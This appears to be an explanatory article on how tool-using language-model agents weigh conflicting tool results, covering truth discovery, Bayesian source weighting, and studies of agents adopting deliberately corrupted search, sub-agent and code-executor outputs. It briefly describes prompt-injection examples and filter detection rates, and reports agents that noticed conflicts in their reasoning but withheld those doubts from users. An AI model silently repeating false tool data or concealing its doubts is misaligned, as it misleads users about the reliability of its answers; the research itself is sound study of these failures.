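# How tool-using agents should weigh conflicting claims from sources of unknown reliability

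## Conflicting tool results and what an agent knows about their sources

A tool-using agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by calling other programs. It can query a search engine, look up a database record, run code it has written, or hand part of the job to another model. Each tool returns text, which the model reads before deciding what to do next. The tools draw on different material and all of them are sometimes wrong, so their results occasionally disagree and the agent has to decide what to believe. Database researchers faced the same problem in the 2000s, when they began to merge records from many websites. They developed truth discovery, a family of methods that estimate from the claims alone which claims are true and how reliable each source is.

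Suppose a user is filling in an insurance form and asks an agent when a flight departed. The airline's database returns 18:15, while a flight-tracking website and a web search both return 18:32. A majority vote would pick 18:32, but the agent does not know how often each source is right, whether the search engine took its figure from the tracking site, or whether all three mean the same thing by "departed".

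A *source* is anything that supplies a claim to the agent, such as a web page, a database, a code executor or another model. A *claim* is one source's answer to a given question, so the agent above has three claims, two of which give the same answer. *Reliability*, which much of the literature calls accuracy, is the probability that a source's claim is true for a stated kind of question. An airline may be reliable about its own timetable but not about hotel prices. *Dependence* is a link between sources, such as copying or a shared base model, that makes them err together. *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and who or what passed it on.

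Of these, provenance is usually the easiest to observe. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a memory store for agents that labels each entry by the channel it arrived on, ranking the user's own words above web pages and tool output. Labeling an entry doesn't require knowing whether it is true. This makes the labels easy to assign but limits their usefulness, since an entry may be accurate or wrong whatever its channel's rank.

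### Three kinds of conflict

A tool's result can clash with what the model learned in training, with another tool's result, or with the user's instruction.

A model's memory, which researchers also call its parametric knowledge, is what it learned in training. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, put each question to a model twice, once with tools and once without, and counted a conflict wherever the two answers differed. Either side may be out of date, the tool's data may be wrong, or the model may have picked the wrong tool or misread its output. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of the test questions, with the tool-based answer right on 7.2%, the remembered one on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. When Qwen-2.5 72B's answers differed, the remembered one was right more often (11.6% of all test questions, against 8.3% for the tool-based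 one). Always trusting the tool in a conflict would therefore have worked better than always trusting memory for GPT-4o, but worse for Qwen. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would give other figures.

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) test how models weigh their own memory against a tool result. They take 542 factual questions, check what each model answers from memory, and then supply a tool result they know to be correct or false. This gives four cases: memory and tool are both right, only memory is right, only the tool is right, or both are wrong. In the last case the model should reject both answers and report the conflict, so a model that always prefers memory or always prefers the tool cannot pass all four.

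When two tools disagree, a model often can't use its memory to decide between them. It can't have learned in training when yesterday's flight left, for example. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual name for this kind of disagreement, inter-context conflict, which means that pieces of text in the model's prompt contradict one another. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) offers a simple way to detect it, in which a reader, human or machine, answers the question from one page at a time to see whether the answers differ. This works without knowing the correct answer, but it doesn't show which page is right.

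When a tool's output conflicts with the user's instruction, the agent has to decide whose instructions to follow, not which claim to believe. For example, the user might ask for the cheapest ticket while a web page contains text ordering the agent to buy from a particular vendor. Developers handle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions a model should obey. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) notes that text from tools has the lowest privilege in this hierarchy. The hierarchy does not settle factual disagreements. If the user writes that the plane left at 18:00 and the airline's database returns 18:15, the agent should treat the user as one more source, because the authority to give instructions does not make the user's factual claims correct.

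### False data and hidden instructions

Much of the security work on agents concerns prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions placed in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. A page that tells the agent to forward the user's inbox is an example. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) describes prompt injection as a failure to separate instructions from data. But an agent that separates them perfectly, obeying only its user and treating everything else as information, can still go wrong if the information is false, as when a page lists the wrong departure time.

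Filters that look for injections do very little to stop wrong data. Karunanidhi, whose company makes a product with a four-stage screen, tested that screen and found that it caught 83.2% of the instructions hidden in a standard set of tool outputs. But it refused none of 360 plain false statements that a language model had written in a single pass, such as that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when the number was 20. These statements made up about 1.2% of the stored memory, and the share of questions that the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

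Rai (2026) got nearly the same result with a different detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*. The detector caught 99.4% of the attacks in its own test set, but only 0.7% of 300 passages with fabricated facts from a public benchmark. Before it was trained on injections, the same small model flagged 14.3% of those passages. Rai's explanation is that the training made the model better at detecting commands but weakened a less specific tendency to flag other text.

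Karunanidhi argues that no better filter of this kind would help, because nothing in the wording of a false statement marks it as false. A filter could only spot the wrong playlist count if it already had the right one. The claim is a little too strong, since background knowledge does catch absurdities. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which false values were planted in search results. Agents mostly recognized unrelated values as false, such as "11" for the German chancellor, but mostly accepted plausible ones, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz. Karunanidhi's argument therefore holds for the plausible wrong number. OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion about injections. The most effective ones now resemble social engineering, with an invented business context around the request, and catching them has become as hard for a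 filter as detecting a lie.

### Conflicts that are only apparent

Two results that look different often don't disagree, so an agent needs to check whether they do before weighing them against each other. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2012) collected data from 55 stock websites in July 2011 and 38 flight websites in December 2011, choosing these subjects because they expected the data to be clean. They ignored small differences, up to ten minutes for a time and about 1% for a typical number. Even so, 70% of the items, such as one stock's trading volume on one day, had more than one value. Ambiguity caused nearly half of these conflicts, outdated data about 20%, and plain error about 30%.

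Those shares are rough because they come from a hand check of 25 items in each subject, five of them chosen for having the most values. The causes also differed greatly between the two subjects. Among the stock items, ambiguity accounted for 52% and stale data for 34%, and the researchers could find no explanation but error for only 11%. Among the flight items, error accounted for 56%, ambiguity for 33% and stale data for 11%.

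Some of the conflicts came from mundane ambiguities. One site gave a dividend per quarter and another per year. A "52-week low" could include or exclude the current day's price. After the company Sybase left the stock market, a few sites attached its old symbol to a different firm. Some flight sites gave the time of takeoff as the departure time, while most gave the time the plane left the gate. Other conflicts were real. For one American Airlines flight on 8 December 2011, three sites each showed a different scheduled arrival time, and only one matched the airline's.

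These figures are fifteen years old and come from databases, whereas agents mostly read web pages. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had trained annotators read Google results for 458 queries and sort the disagreements:

| What the annotators found | Queries |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Different answers that can all be true | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
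| Some results outdated | 62 |
| Some results false or misleading | 5 |

The queries came from collections known to provoke conflict, so the table does not show how often an ordinary search returns conflicting results. It does suggest that outright falsehoods are rare among the top results, at least for questions where nobody is trying to manipulate the results. Some of the falsehoods also look like honest mistakes. One page gave a television season's release date as 30 May 2017, which was the day the season ended.

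*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to a natural rate of conflict between sources. In April 2025, the researchers ran 1,508 questions on baby care and pregnancy, built from real search queries. Google showed both an AI-written summary and a passage quoted from a website on 322 result pages, and 32% of these pairs were inconsistent. Few were direct contradictions, which made up 1.8% of all pairs. Mismatched numbers made up 18.7%, and the remaining inconsistent pairs differed in other ways, such as the conditions attached to a piece of advice. The audit covers only one topic and one company's search engine.

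Sometimes results conflict because the question is ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example "capital of Georgia", to which Tbilisi and Atlanta are both correct answers, and *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, cites a 2020 finding that over half of the natural questions in one large collection were ambiguous. In other cases, the results the agent sees leave out context. Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came" and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, including the start of different company divisions and the release of the first cars, so an agent could resolve the apparent contradiction by opening the pages.

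An agent should first establish whether two claims answer the same question as of the same date. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) splits the diagnosis into yes/no questions about a set of search results: whether the answers differ beyond wording, whether all of them could be correct at once, whether the matter is one of opinion, whether the answer has changed over time, and, last, whether some result is false. In the insurance case, 18:15 may be when the plane left the gate and 18:32 when it took off. Both times would then be correct, and the agent would only have to find out which one the form requires.

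Skipping this step can cause lasting errors if the agent keeps a record of which sources were right. In the stock data, four popular financial sites scored above 90% for accuracy and Bloomberg scored 83%. Li and colleagues suspect that Bloomberg defined some statistics, such as earnings per share, differently. If so, an agent that kept such a record would learn to distrust Bloomberg because of a difference in definitions.

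### Bayes' rule and the circular problem

Some conflicts survive all this, and then the agent has to weigh one claim against another. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a statement once some evidence has come in. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false; a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule then reads:

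odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the statement is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an airline cancelled one flight in five on a stormy day, and the agent wants to know whether a particular flight was cancelled. The odds of cancellation start at 1 to 4. A status website lists the flight as cancelled. If the site correctly lists 90% of cancelled flights as cancelled and wrongly lists 5% of the others as cancelled, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. The odds become 18 to 4, and the probability of cancellation rises from 20% to about 82%.

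A second site, with the same error rates but independent errors, then lists the flight as flown. It does that for 10% of cancelled flights and 95% of flown ones, a ratio of about 0.105, which lowers the probability of cancellation to 32%. That is still above the original 20% because these sites are wrong about 10% of cancelled flights but only 5% of flown ones. If the second site had agreed with the first, the odds of cancellation would have risen to 81 to 1, unless it had merely copied the first site, in which case they should have stayed at 4.5 to 1.

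The arithmetic is easy once the agent has the 90% and the 5%. Measuring them requires comparing the site's past reports with what actually happened, but an agent mostly learns what happened from other sources, whose error rates it doesn't know either. Li and colleagues had the same problem. For their stock data, they treated a vote among five well-known financial websites as the truth. Bloomberg was one of the five, so its 83% measures its agreement with a vote it took part in.

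Truth discovery methods estimate the correct answers and the reliability of the sources together. A typical method starts by assuming, for example, that all sources are equally reliable, and picks the most likely answer to each question. It then scores every source against those answers, uses the scores to pick again, and repeats until the scores stop changing. On the stock and flight data, such methods found the correct value for 96% of items on average, but they had thousands of items on which to compare the sites. An agent with three answers to one question has almost no data for scoring its sources this way.

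## What current agents do with false tool results

An agent has to reply to the user even when it has no way to score its sources. To see what agents do in that position, researchers give them *corrupted returns*, tool results altered to be false but still look normal. Because they know both the true answer and the planted one, they can check which one the agent gives the user.

Yang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, ran this test on 14 models with three tools. In the search test, agents answered 418 factual questions and could write their own queries and search any number of times. A separate language model rewrote the results of every search before the agent saw them, so that they supported a wrong answer chosen in advance. Searching again therefore brought back the same wrong answer.

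In the sub-agent test, the agent had to summarize three named documents that it never saw. It could ask another model to summarize each one, and that model returned five sentences, one of which contained a false claim. One such summary described the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

For the code executor, the researchers used 300 arithmetic problems. They ran the agent's program correctly, then multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor that stayed the same within each problem. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign. Running the code again therefore gave the same wrong number, but an agent could still have detected the fault by printing a number it already knew, such as 1.

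The *adoption rate* is the share of runs with a corrupted tool result in which the agent's final answer repeats the false content. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions the agent answers correctly without the tool, defined here as at least two correct answers in three attempts.

### How often the false value gets through

These are the averages over the 14 models:

| Tool | What the researchers planted | Adoption rate | Override rate |
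|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | An invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | The answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | A number off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
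| Code executor | A number off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The second row shows that agents accepted people and places that don't exist, and years such as 54543, about three times as often as they accepted real answers to a different question. This may be because a made-up name is still the right type of answer when the question asks for a name.

All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tool. After reading the corrupted search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but never orbited.

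No model consistently resisted false tool results. Muse-Glimmer-30B repeated only 4.9% of the plausible errors from the code executor but 67.7% of those from search. GPT-5.4-nano repeated 60.4% and 83.4%, respectively. Letting a model reason at length before answering helped in most comparisons. The larger Qwen3 model, for example, repeated 57.7% of plausible search errors with reasoning and 75.7% without it.

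Agents were much more likely to adopt arithmetic errors that were hard to spot. They adopted 56.3% of plausible errors that kept the right sign, but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. They adopted 13.0% of errors in addition and 57.1% of errors in logarithms, which are much harder to check by eye.

Most of the 14 are small or cheap models, so the researchers also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using 90 of the questions. These models adopted the plausible wrong answer in 49% to 59% of exposed runs and had override rates of 33% to 40%. Those results are better than the average of the 14 but no better than those of the best, Gemini-3.7-flash, whose override rate was 21.3% on the full set. The samples are small (the 95% interval on Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%), and newer models have appeared since.

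The problem persisted in longer tasks. Six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. They got over 98% of the tasks right with accurate tools. With both tools corrupted, they got 26% right when the fact came from a sub-agent and 20% when it came from search.

### Whether trusting the tool is a mistake

The adoption rate counts an agent as failing when it repeats a false search result, even if it didn't know the answer and had nothing better to go on. Repeating the result is sensible in that case, because people give agents tools that are usually more reliable than the agent's memory. Six of the models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly from memory, and 94% when the search results were accurate.

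Much of this objection does not apply to the override rate, which counts only questions to which the agent already knew the right answer. In the search test, adoption of plausible errors rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly, as one would expect if agents rely more on search when their own knowledge may be out of date. But the override rate stayed between 53% and 57% regardless of how quickly the facts change. So even on stable facts that they could recall, the models gave up the right answer more than half the time.

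Zero isn't the right target for the override rate either, because an agent can give the correct answer from memory without being able to tell that it is correct. If its memory is right half the time and search is right 94% of the time, always accepting the search result is a decent policy, yet its override rate is 100%. Lucky guesses also inflate the rate in some tests. In one, seven models answered four-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's reading report, and a corrupted report overrode 91.9% of their correct answers. The models scored 99% with an uncorrupted report but only 40% without one, so some of the overridden answers must have been lucky guesses.

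What one really wants to know is how sure the model was before the tool spoke up against it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, measured this directly. They recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer before and after using Python or Wikipedia, and described the change with a simple formula in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds after = log-odds before + λ × (log-odds supported by the tool − log-odds before)

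Here λ is the authority the model gives the tool, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (rely on it entirely). The researchers prove that if the tool's expected support for the correct answer is no stronger than the model's own, the best λ is zero. If the tool's support is stronger, some positive λ is better than zero.

The data fit the prediction. When the tool's support was at least as strong as the model's own belief, Qwen3-Coder-30B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 0.5% of cases, and the probability it assigned to the right answer rose by an average of 23 percentage points. When its own belief was stronger, it switched in 15.2% of cases, and the probability fell by 11 points.

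Some of this decline is expected, because a model that starts out confident and correct can only get worse. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the observed changes among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. The shuffled data still produced two-thirds as many falls below 50%, so the models giving the tool too much authority could explain about a third of the falls.

The rule is also hard for an agent to follow because it depends on the probability given to the *correct* answer. While working, an agent has access only to its confidence in the answer it currently favors.

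Zhao and colleagues then took clues that had already misled a model and put the same words into different prompts, with no tool running. Averaged over three models, the clue overturned a confident correct answer 50% of the time when the prompt presented it as tool output and 44% when it appeared as plain context. The figure was 69% in a prompt framed as reflection and 19% with an added instruction limiting the clue's authority. Some difference is reasonable, since a calculator deserves more trust than an unattributed note, but a call to reflect adds no evidence.

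The comparison by Yang and colleagues shows an even larger gap for arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same kind of wrong number in the prompt. For search results and summaries, it made little difference whether the user or the tool supplied them. The prompt in the executor test told the agent to solve the problem with the tool, which probably explains some of the gap. It is also reasonable to trust Python more than most users on logarithms. Even so, the 1.8% rate shows that these models could usually get the right number when they worked it out themselves.

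False tool results can mislead models that read images even when the correct evidence is in the prompt, so uncertain memory can't explain the error. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) asked a model whether an object was visible in a photograph that contained it. The model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.99 after a true report from an object detector, but 0.14 after a false report that the detector had found nothing.

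False tool results did less damage in ordinary runs with real tools. When the model's answer had been right and a tool's output was wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This estimate is rough because two rounds of automatic labeling disagreed on 35% of the calls. Over all 15,782 calls, the tools corrected a wrong answer 11.8% of the time and made a right one wrong 9.9% of the time, so their net benefit was small.

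### Doubts that never reach the user

Agents often behaved as if something was wrong. Nearly every model in the arithmetic test called the executor more often when it returned corrupted results than when it returned correct ones. Yang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning in runs where they gave the user the false value. In such arithmetic runs, the two Qwen models that reason at length mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time, and wrote down the correct number 73% and 64% of the time.

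The label "conflict" here also covers remarks about rounding or formatting, so the correct number is stronger evidence than this label. The GPT models had far lower rates, with a conflict in 4% and 14% of the arithmetic runs, but OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, which can easily leave out a passing doubt.

The agents rarely told the user about these doubts. Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content also warned that the tool's result might be unreliable. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse, which gave one in about half of the search runs where it repeated false content. Without Muse, the rate is 1.5%.

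The standard prompt didn't ask for a warning, and the agent had to end with a short final answer, but it could write anything before that line. Deferring to Python over its own mental arithmetic is defensible, but failing to mention that it had worked out a different number is much harder to defend.

### One false result among honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports far more encouraging results. The experimenters started with successful runs on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. They replaced one tool output on which the answer depended, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. Across 3,175 such runs, with three models and six kinds of false or missing evidence, the agents still reached the correct answer 87.5% of the time.

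Agents did better in the ICML study mainly because the next search after a false result could return the truth, whereas Yang and colleagues corrupted every return. It also helped that the agents had already answered every question correctly with uncorrupted tools. Newer models don't explain the better result, since GPT-4.1, which recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, is older than most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. Llama-3.3-70B, which is older still, recovered in 71% to 78%.

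The ICML study resembles the practical case of finding one outdated page among several good ones, where an agent that keeps reading will probably recover. The tests by Yang and colleagues are closer to querying a database with a wrong entry or a sub-agent that has misread a document, since both repeat the same error however often the agent asks.

Even when the agents recovered, they mostly did so silently. In 54.8% of the runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence, but usually didn't notice when evidence was fluent and false. A silent recovery gives the user the right answer to that one question, but nobody learns that the tool is faulty. The right answer alone also doesn't show whether the agent rejected the false result or just read a better one later.

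### Reliable sources and popular ones

In all these tests the agent had little reason to prefer one source over another. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take account of who is making a claim. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio in a certain year. Then they told the model that a named news site had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was the true value multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. They chose 132 news sites to include popular and obscure ones, both reliable and unreliable according to a score that combines several existing ratings. They ran about 670,000 trials.

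They define two measures. *Source discernment* is the correlation between how far the model moves its answer and how reliable the source is. *Truth discernment* is the correlation between how far the model moves and how much closer to the truth the claim is than the model's first answer:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Suppose the truth is 100 and the model first says 80. A claim of 100 has an improvement of 20, and a claim of 50 has an improvement of 20 − 50 = −30. A discerning model would change its answer more in response to the first claim than the second. Both measures use rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

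Source discernment was close to zero for every model, between 0.02 and 0.06. Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to move further in response to the worse claims, to 0.22 for GPT-5. The models moved from a wrong answer towards the truth in 21.3% of trials, and from a wrong answer to one even further from the truth in 22.1%. They abandoned a correct answer in another 8.2%.

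The models mostly ignored the name of the source. A site's popularity mattered slightly more than its reliability, but the correlations, 0.07 and 0.03, are both too small to show that models follow popular outlets.

The correlation may understate what the models can do, for three reasons. It combines questions whose answers differ enormously in size, so much of the variation in how far a model moves comes from the question. It also includes trials where the model was already right and should keep its answer whatever the source. And a news site's general rating is weak evidence of its accuracy on teacher-to-pupil ratios.

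A second measure deals with the first of these problems by comparing pairs of trials with the same question and the same size of error. The models moved further for the more reliable source in 51% to 52% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if they ignored the source. Ties count as half, which also pulls the figure towards 50%, but there is little sign that they mask a strong preference.

Source discernment did not change when Ashkinaze and colleagues presented the claim to GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini as something the model had found in a web search. They ran this check because the models had otherwise heard about each claim secondhand and might have been rightly discounting hearsay.

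The newest model in the study is GPT-5, from 2025, so the exact figures are out of date and the trend is more informative. Larger and newer models were generally better at truth discernment but not consistently better at source discernment, on which GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4o.

The models could judge sources moderately well and act on that judgment to some extent, but they rarely did so unasked. One prompt had them rate a site's reliability before answering again, and told them to change their answers more for reliable sources. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the combined score, and source discernment rose to 0.089. Measured against the models' own ratings instead, source discernment was 0.46. Another prompt, which described the task as Bayesian updating, also improved source discernment but worsened truth discernment, because the models changed their answers too readily.

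### Remedies and their cost

Any remedy for overreliance must also be tested on correct tool results, because an agent can avoid repeating a tool's mistakes by ignoring its tools altogether. Yang and colleagues did this for most of the remedies they tried. The first three were instructions added to the prompt. COMPARE has the agent compare the central claim with what it already knows before answering. When a result conflicts with the agent's knowledge, VERIFY has it make one further check of a different kind, such as querying another source or doing the calculation a different way. DISCLOSE has the agent report conflicting evidence to the user and explain its choice.

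The first figure in each table cell is accuracy with correct returns, and the second is the adoption rate with plausible errors, averaged over six models.

| Tool | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

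VERIFY has the best balance because it lowers adoption with all three tools and does almost no harm when the tools are right. But adoption in search is still 70%, so the problem is far from solved. The improvement in search is also smaller than it looks, because the planted answer reached the agent in different sets of runs under different prompts. On the questions where it reached the agent under both prompts, VERIFY cut adoption by 4.0 points and COMPARE by 5.3.

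Every new search in the test returned corrupted results, so an agent that followed the VERIFY instruction by searching again could at best become suspicious, never find the truth. In arithmetic, where a model can check the result without the executor, GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell from 60% to 31% with VERIFY. The instruction might help much more when uncorrupted sources are available, as in the ICML study, but that has not been tested.

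When search results were correct, COMPARE lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5% but changed the accuracy of each of the other five models by less than one point. Qwen3-30B seems to have answered many questions from memory instead of searching, since under COMPARE it received the planted answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 in a normal run. With the sub-agent, the loss in accuracy was spread over several models.

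DISCLOSE did little to reduce the adoption of false values, and with the sub-agent it raised Muse's adoption rate from 50% to 62%. Reducing adoption is not really its purpose, since an agent can repeat a false value and still warn the user about it.

In another test, the corrupted search results carried labels that either named a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X) or rated reliability, as a number or as "high" or "low". When agents were instructed to consider the label, "low" reduced average adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while adoption with "high" was 74.9%. Agents still adopted 71.5% of results with a reliability score of 0.10. When the prompt didn't mention the labels, they had no measurable effect.

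All the results in a run had the same label, so the agent could never choose a better-rated one. This probably makes labels look less useful than they could be. On the other hand, only false results had labels, and a "low" label on a correct result might well lead agents to discard it.

Further training gave mixed results. The researchers tried four main methods on three open models:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded successful runs, lowered accuracy with correct returns in all three models. For GPT-OSS-20B it also raised adoption by 12 points.
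- Adding runs in which the agent had resisted a false result lowered adoption in one model and raised it in the other two.
- Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses and favors the one that resists, lowered adoption in all three, but by 4.7 points at most. That largest drop came with a loss of 1.7 points in accuracy.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers under both honest and corrupted returns kept accuracy about the same. Adoption fell in one model and rose slightly in two.

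Each experiment used only a few hundred examples, and two of the three models learned from runs recorded with the third. A developer with far more data might still be able to train the habit into a model.

The last remedy, activation steering, changes a model's internal activity while it is writing. A simple classifier that read this activity just after the first arithmetic result could distinguish true results from false ones almost perfectly, even though it was given only runs in which the model went on to accept the result. The activity therefore contained information that the final answer didn't reflect. To use that information, the researchers took the average difference in activity between false and true results and added some of it to the model's activity during generation.

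At low strength, this helped Qwen3-30B. On 100 new problems, its adoption rate fell from 58% to 45%, its accuracy with corrupted returns rose from 23% to 29%, and it still solved every problem when the returns were correct. At four times the strength, its adoption rate dropped to 3%, the lowest in the study, but it solved only 2% of the problems with corrupted returns and 10% of those with correct ones.

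A small amount of steering meant to make Gemma-4-31B less trusting cut its accuracy with corrupted tool results from 17% to 7%. Steering it in the opposite direction, which should have made it more trusting, raised its accuracy to as much as 36%.

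## How much a claim should change belief, given what is known of its source

The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested changed their beliefs about as much in response to an unreliable news site as to a reliable one. Determining how much they should have changed them requires a rule that converts a source's reliability into a weight. The rule is simplest when the agent already knows how accurate the source is, for example from an audit.

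### When the accuracy is known

Take a question with one true answer and n false ones, and a source that gives the true answer with probability A. Assume that when the source errs, it is equally likely to give any of the false answers, so each has a probability of (1 − A)/n. The source then asserts a particular answer with probability A if that answer is true and (1 − A)/n if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule:

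likelihood ratio = nA ÷ (1 − A)

The logarithm of this ratio is the source's *log-odds weight*. The ratios of independent sources multiply, so their weights add. The agent can still take a vote among sources, but it adds their weights instead of counting each source equally.

A claim should raise belief in what it says only if the ratio is above 1. This requires A to be greater than 1/(1 + n), the accuracy of a source that picks at random from all the possible answers. The threshold is 50% for a yes/no question but only 17% for a question with six possible answers. A source that is wrong 60% of the time can therefore still help with the second question, because its errors are spread over five wrong answers.

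Below the threshold, the weight is negative, so the claim is evidence against what it asserts. On a yes/no question, a source that is right 5% of the time is as informative as one that is right 95% of the time, since the agent can believe the opposite of what it says. With six possible answers, the source that is right 5% of the time is much less useful, because ruling out its answer leaves five others.

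*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) uses this weight to merge conflicting databases. In its example, five sources list where five computer scientists work, and only one source, S1, is right about all five.

| Researcher | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
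| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

A majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because S4 and S5 copied from S3. Without the copies, the three remaining sources give three different answers for Carey, so a vote is tied. Dong and colleagues break the tie with accuracies of 97% for S1, 60% for S2 and 40% for S3, and assume that there are five false answers:

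| Carey's employer | Asserted by | Likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | S1 | 5 × 0.97 ÷ 0.03 = 161.7 | 92.1% |
| AT&T | S2 | 5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 | 4.3% |
| BEA | S3 | 5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3 | 1.9% |
| Each of three other answers | nobody | 1 | 0.6% |

If all six answers were equally likely at the start, the probability of each is its ratio divided by the sum of all six, 175.5. (The scores printed in *Data Fusion* differ from these because they do not follow from its own formula, but UCI scores highest either way.) S1 gets an accuracy of 97% rather than 100% because 100% would carry infinite weight, which no amount of evidence from less-than-perfect sources could outweigh.

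An agent that already thinks some answers are more likely than others starts with unequal odds. If it had thought BEA 50 times as likely as any other answer before reading the sources, BEA's 3.3 would become 167, equal to UCI's.

An agent has to estimate each source's accuracy, and the next section explains how to do this without an answer key. The agent must also partly guess how many false answers are possible, and that number matters a great deal when sources agree. Suppose two independent sources, each right 60% of the time, give the same answer. On a yes/no question with even starting odds, that answer is 69% likely to be true. On a question with 100 equally likely answers, it is 99.6% likely to be true, because independent mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong answer.

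But in practice, mistakes cluster on the same wrong answers. Two flight websites that both show the takeoff time as the departure time will give the same wrong answer even if neither copies the other. If nearly all errors fall on one tempting answer, the agent should set n close to 1, however many answers are possible.

### When the reliability is uncertain

An agent that finds a page through a search engine usually has no audit of it. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model this situation with a source that is either fully reliable, so that it always reports the truth, or fully unreliable, so that its reports have nothing to do with the truth. The agent doesn't know which kind it is dealing with. In its simplest form, the model needs three probabilities:

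- h, that the claim is true, as judged before the report
- r, that the source is reliable
- a, that an unreliable source would assert this claim

If the claim is true, the agent can get the report from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happens to assert it, with a total probability of r + (1 − r)a. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source can assert it, with probability (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief in the claim:

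P(claim | report) = h(r + (1 − r)a) ÷ (hr + (1 − r)a)

The same report also changes the agent's trust in the source:

P(reliable | report) = hr ÷ (hr + (1 − r)a)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that a flight was diverted, and an unfamiliar website reports that it was. The agent gives the site a 70% chance of being reliable and assumes that an unreliable site would report a diversion half the time. Its belief in the diversion should rise from 5% to 23%, while its trust in the site should fall from 70% to 19%. The report is some evidence of a diversion, but because diversions are rare, it is also evidence that the site is unreliable.

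If a second, independent site with the same initial trust of 70% also reports the diversion, belief in the diversion rises to 63% and trust in each site recovers to 52%. A third such report raises belief to 91% and trust in each site to 75%, above the initial 70%.

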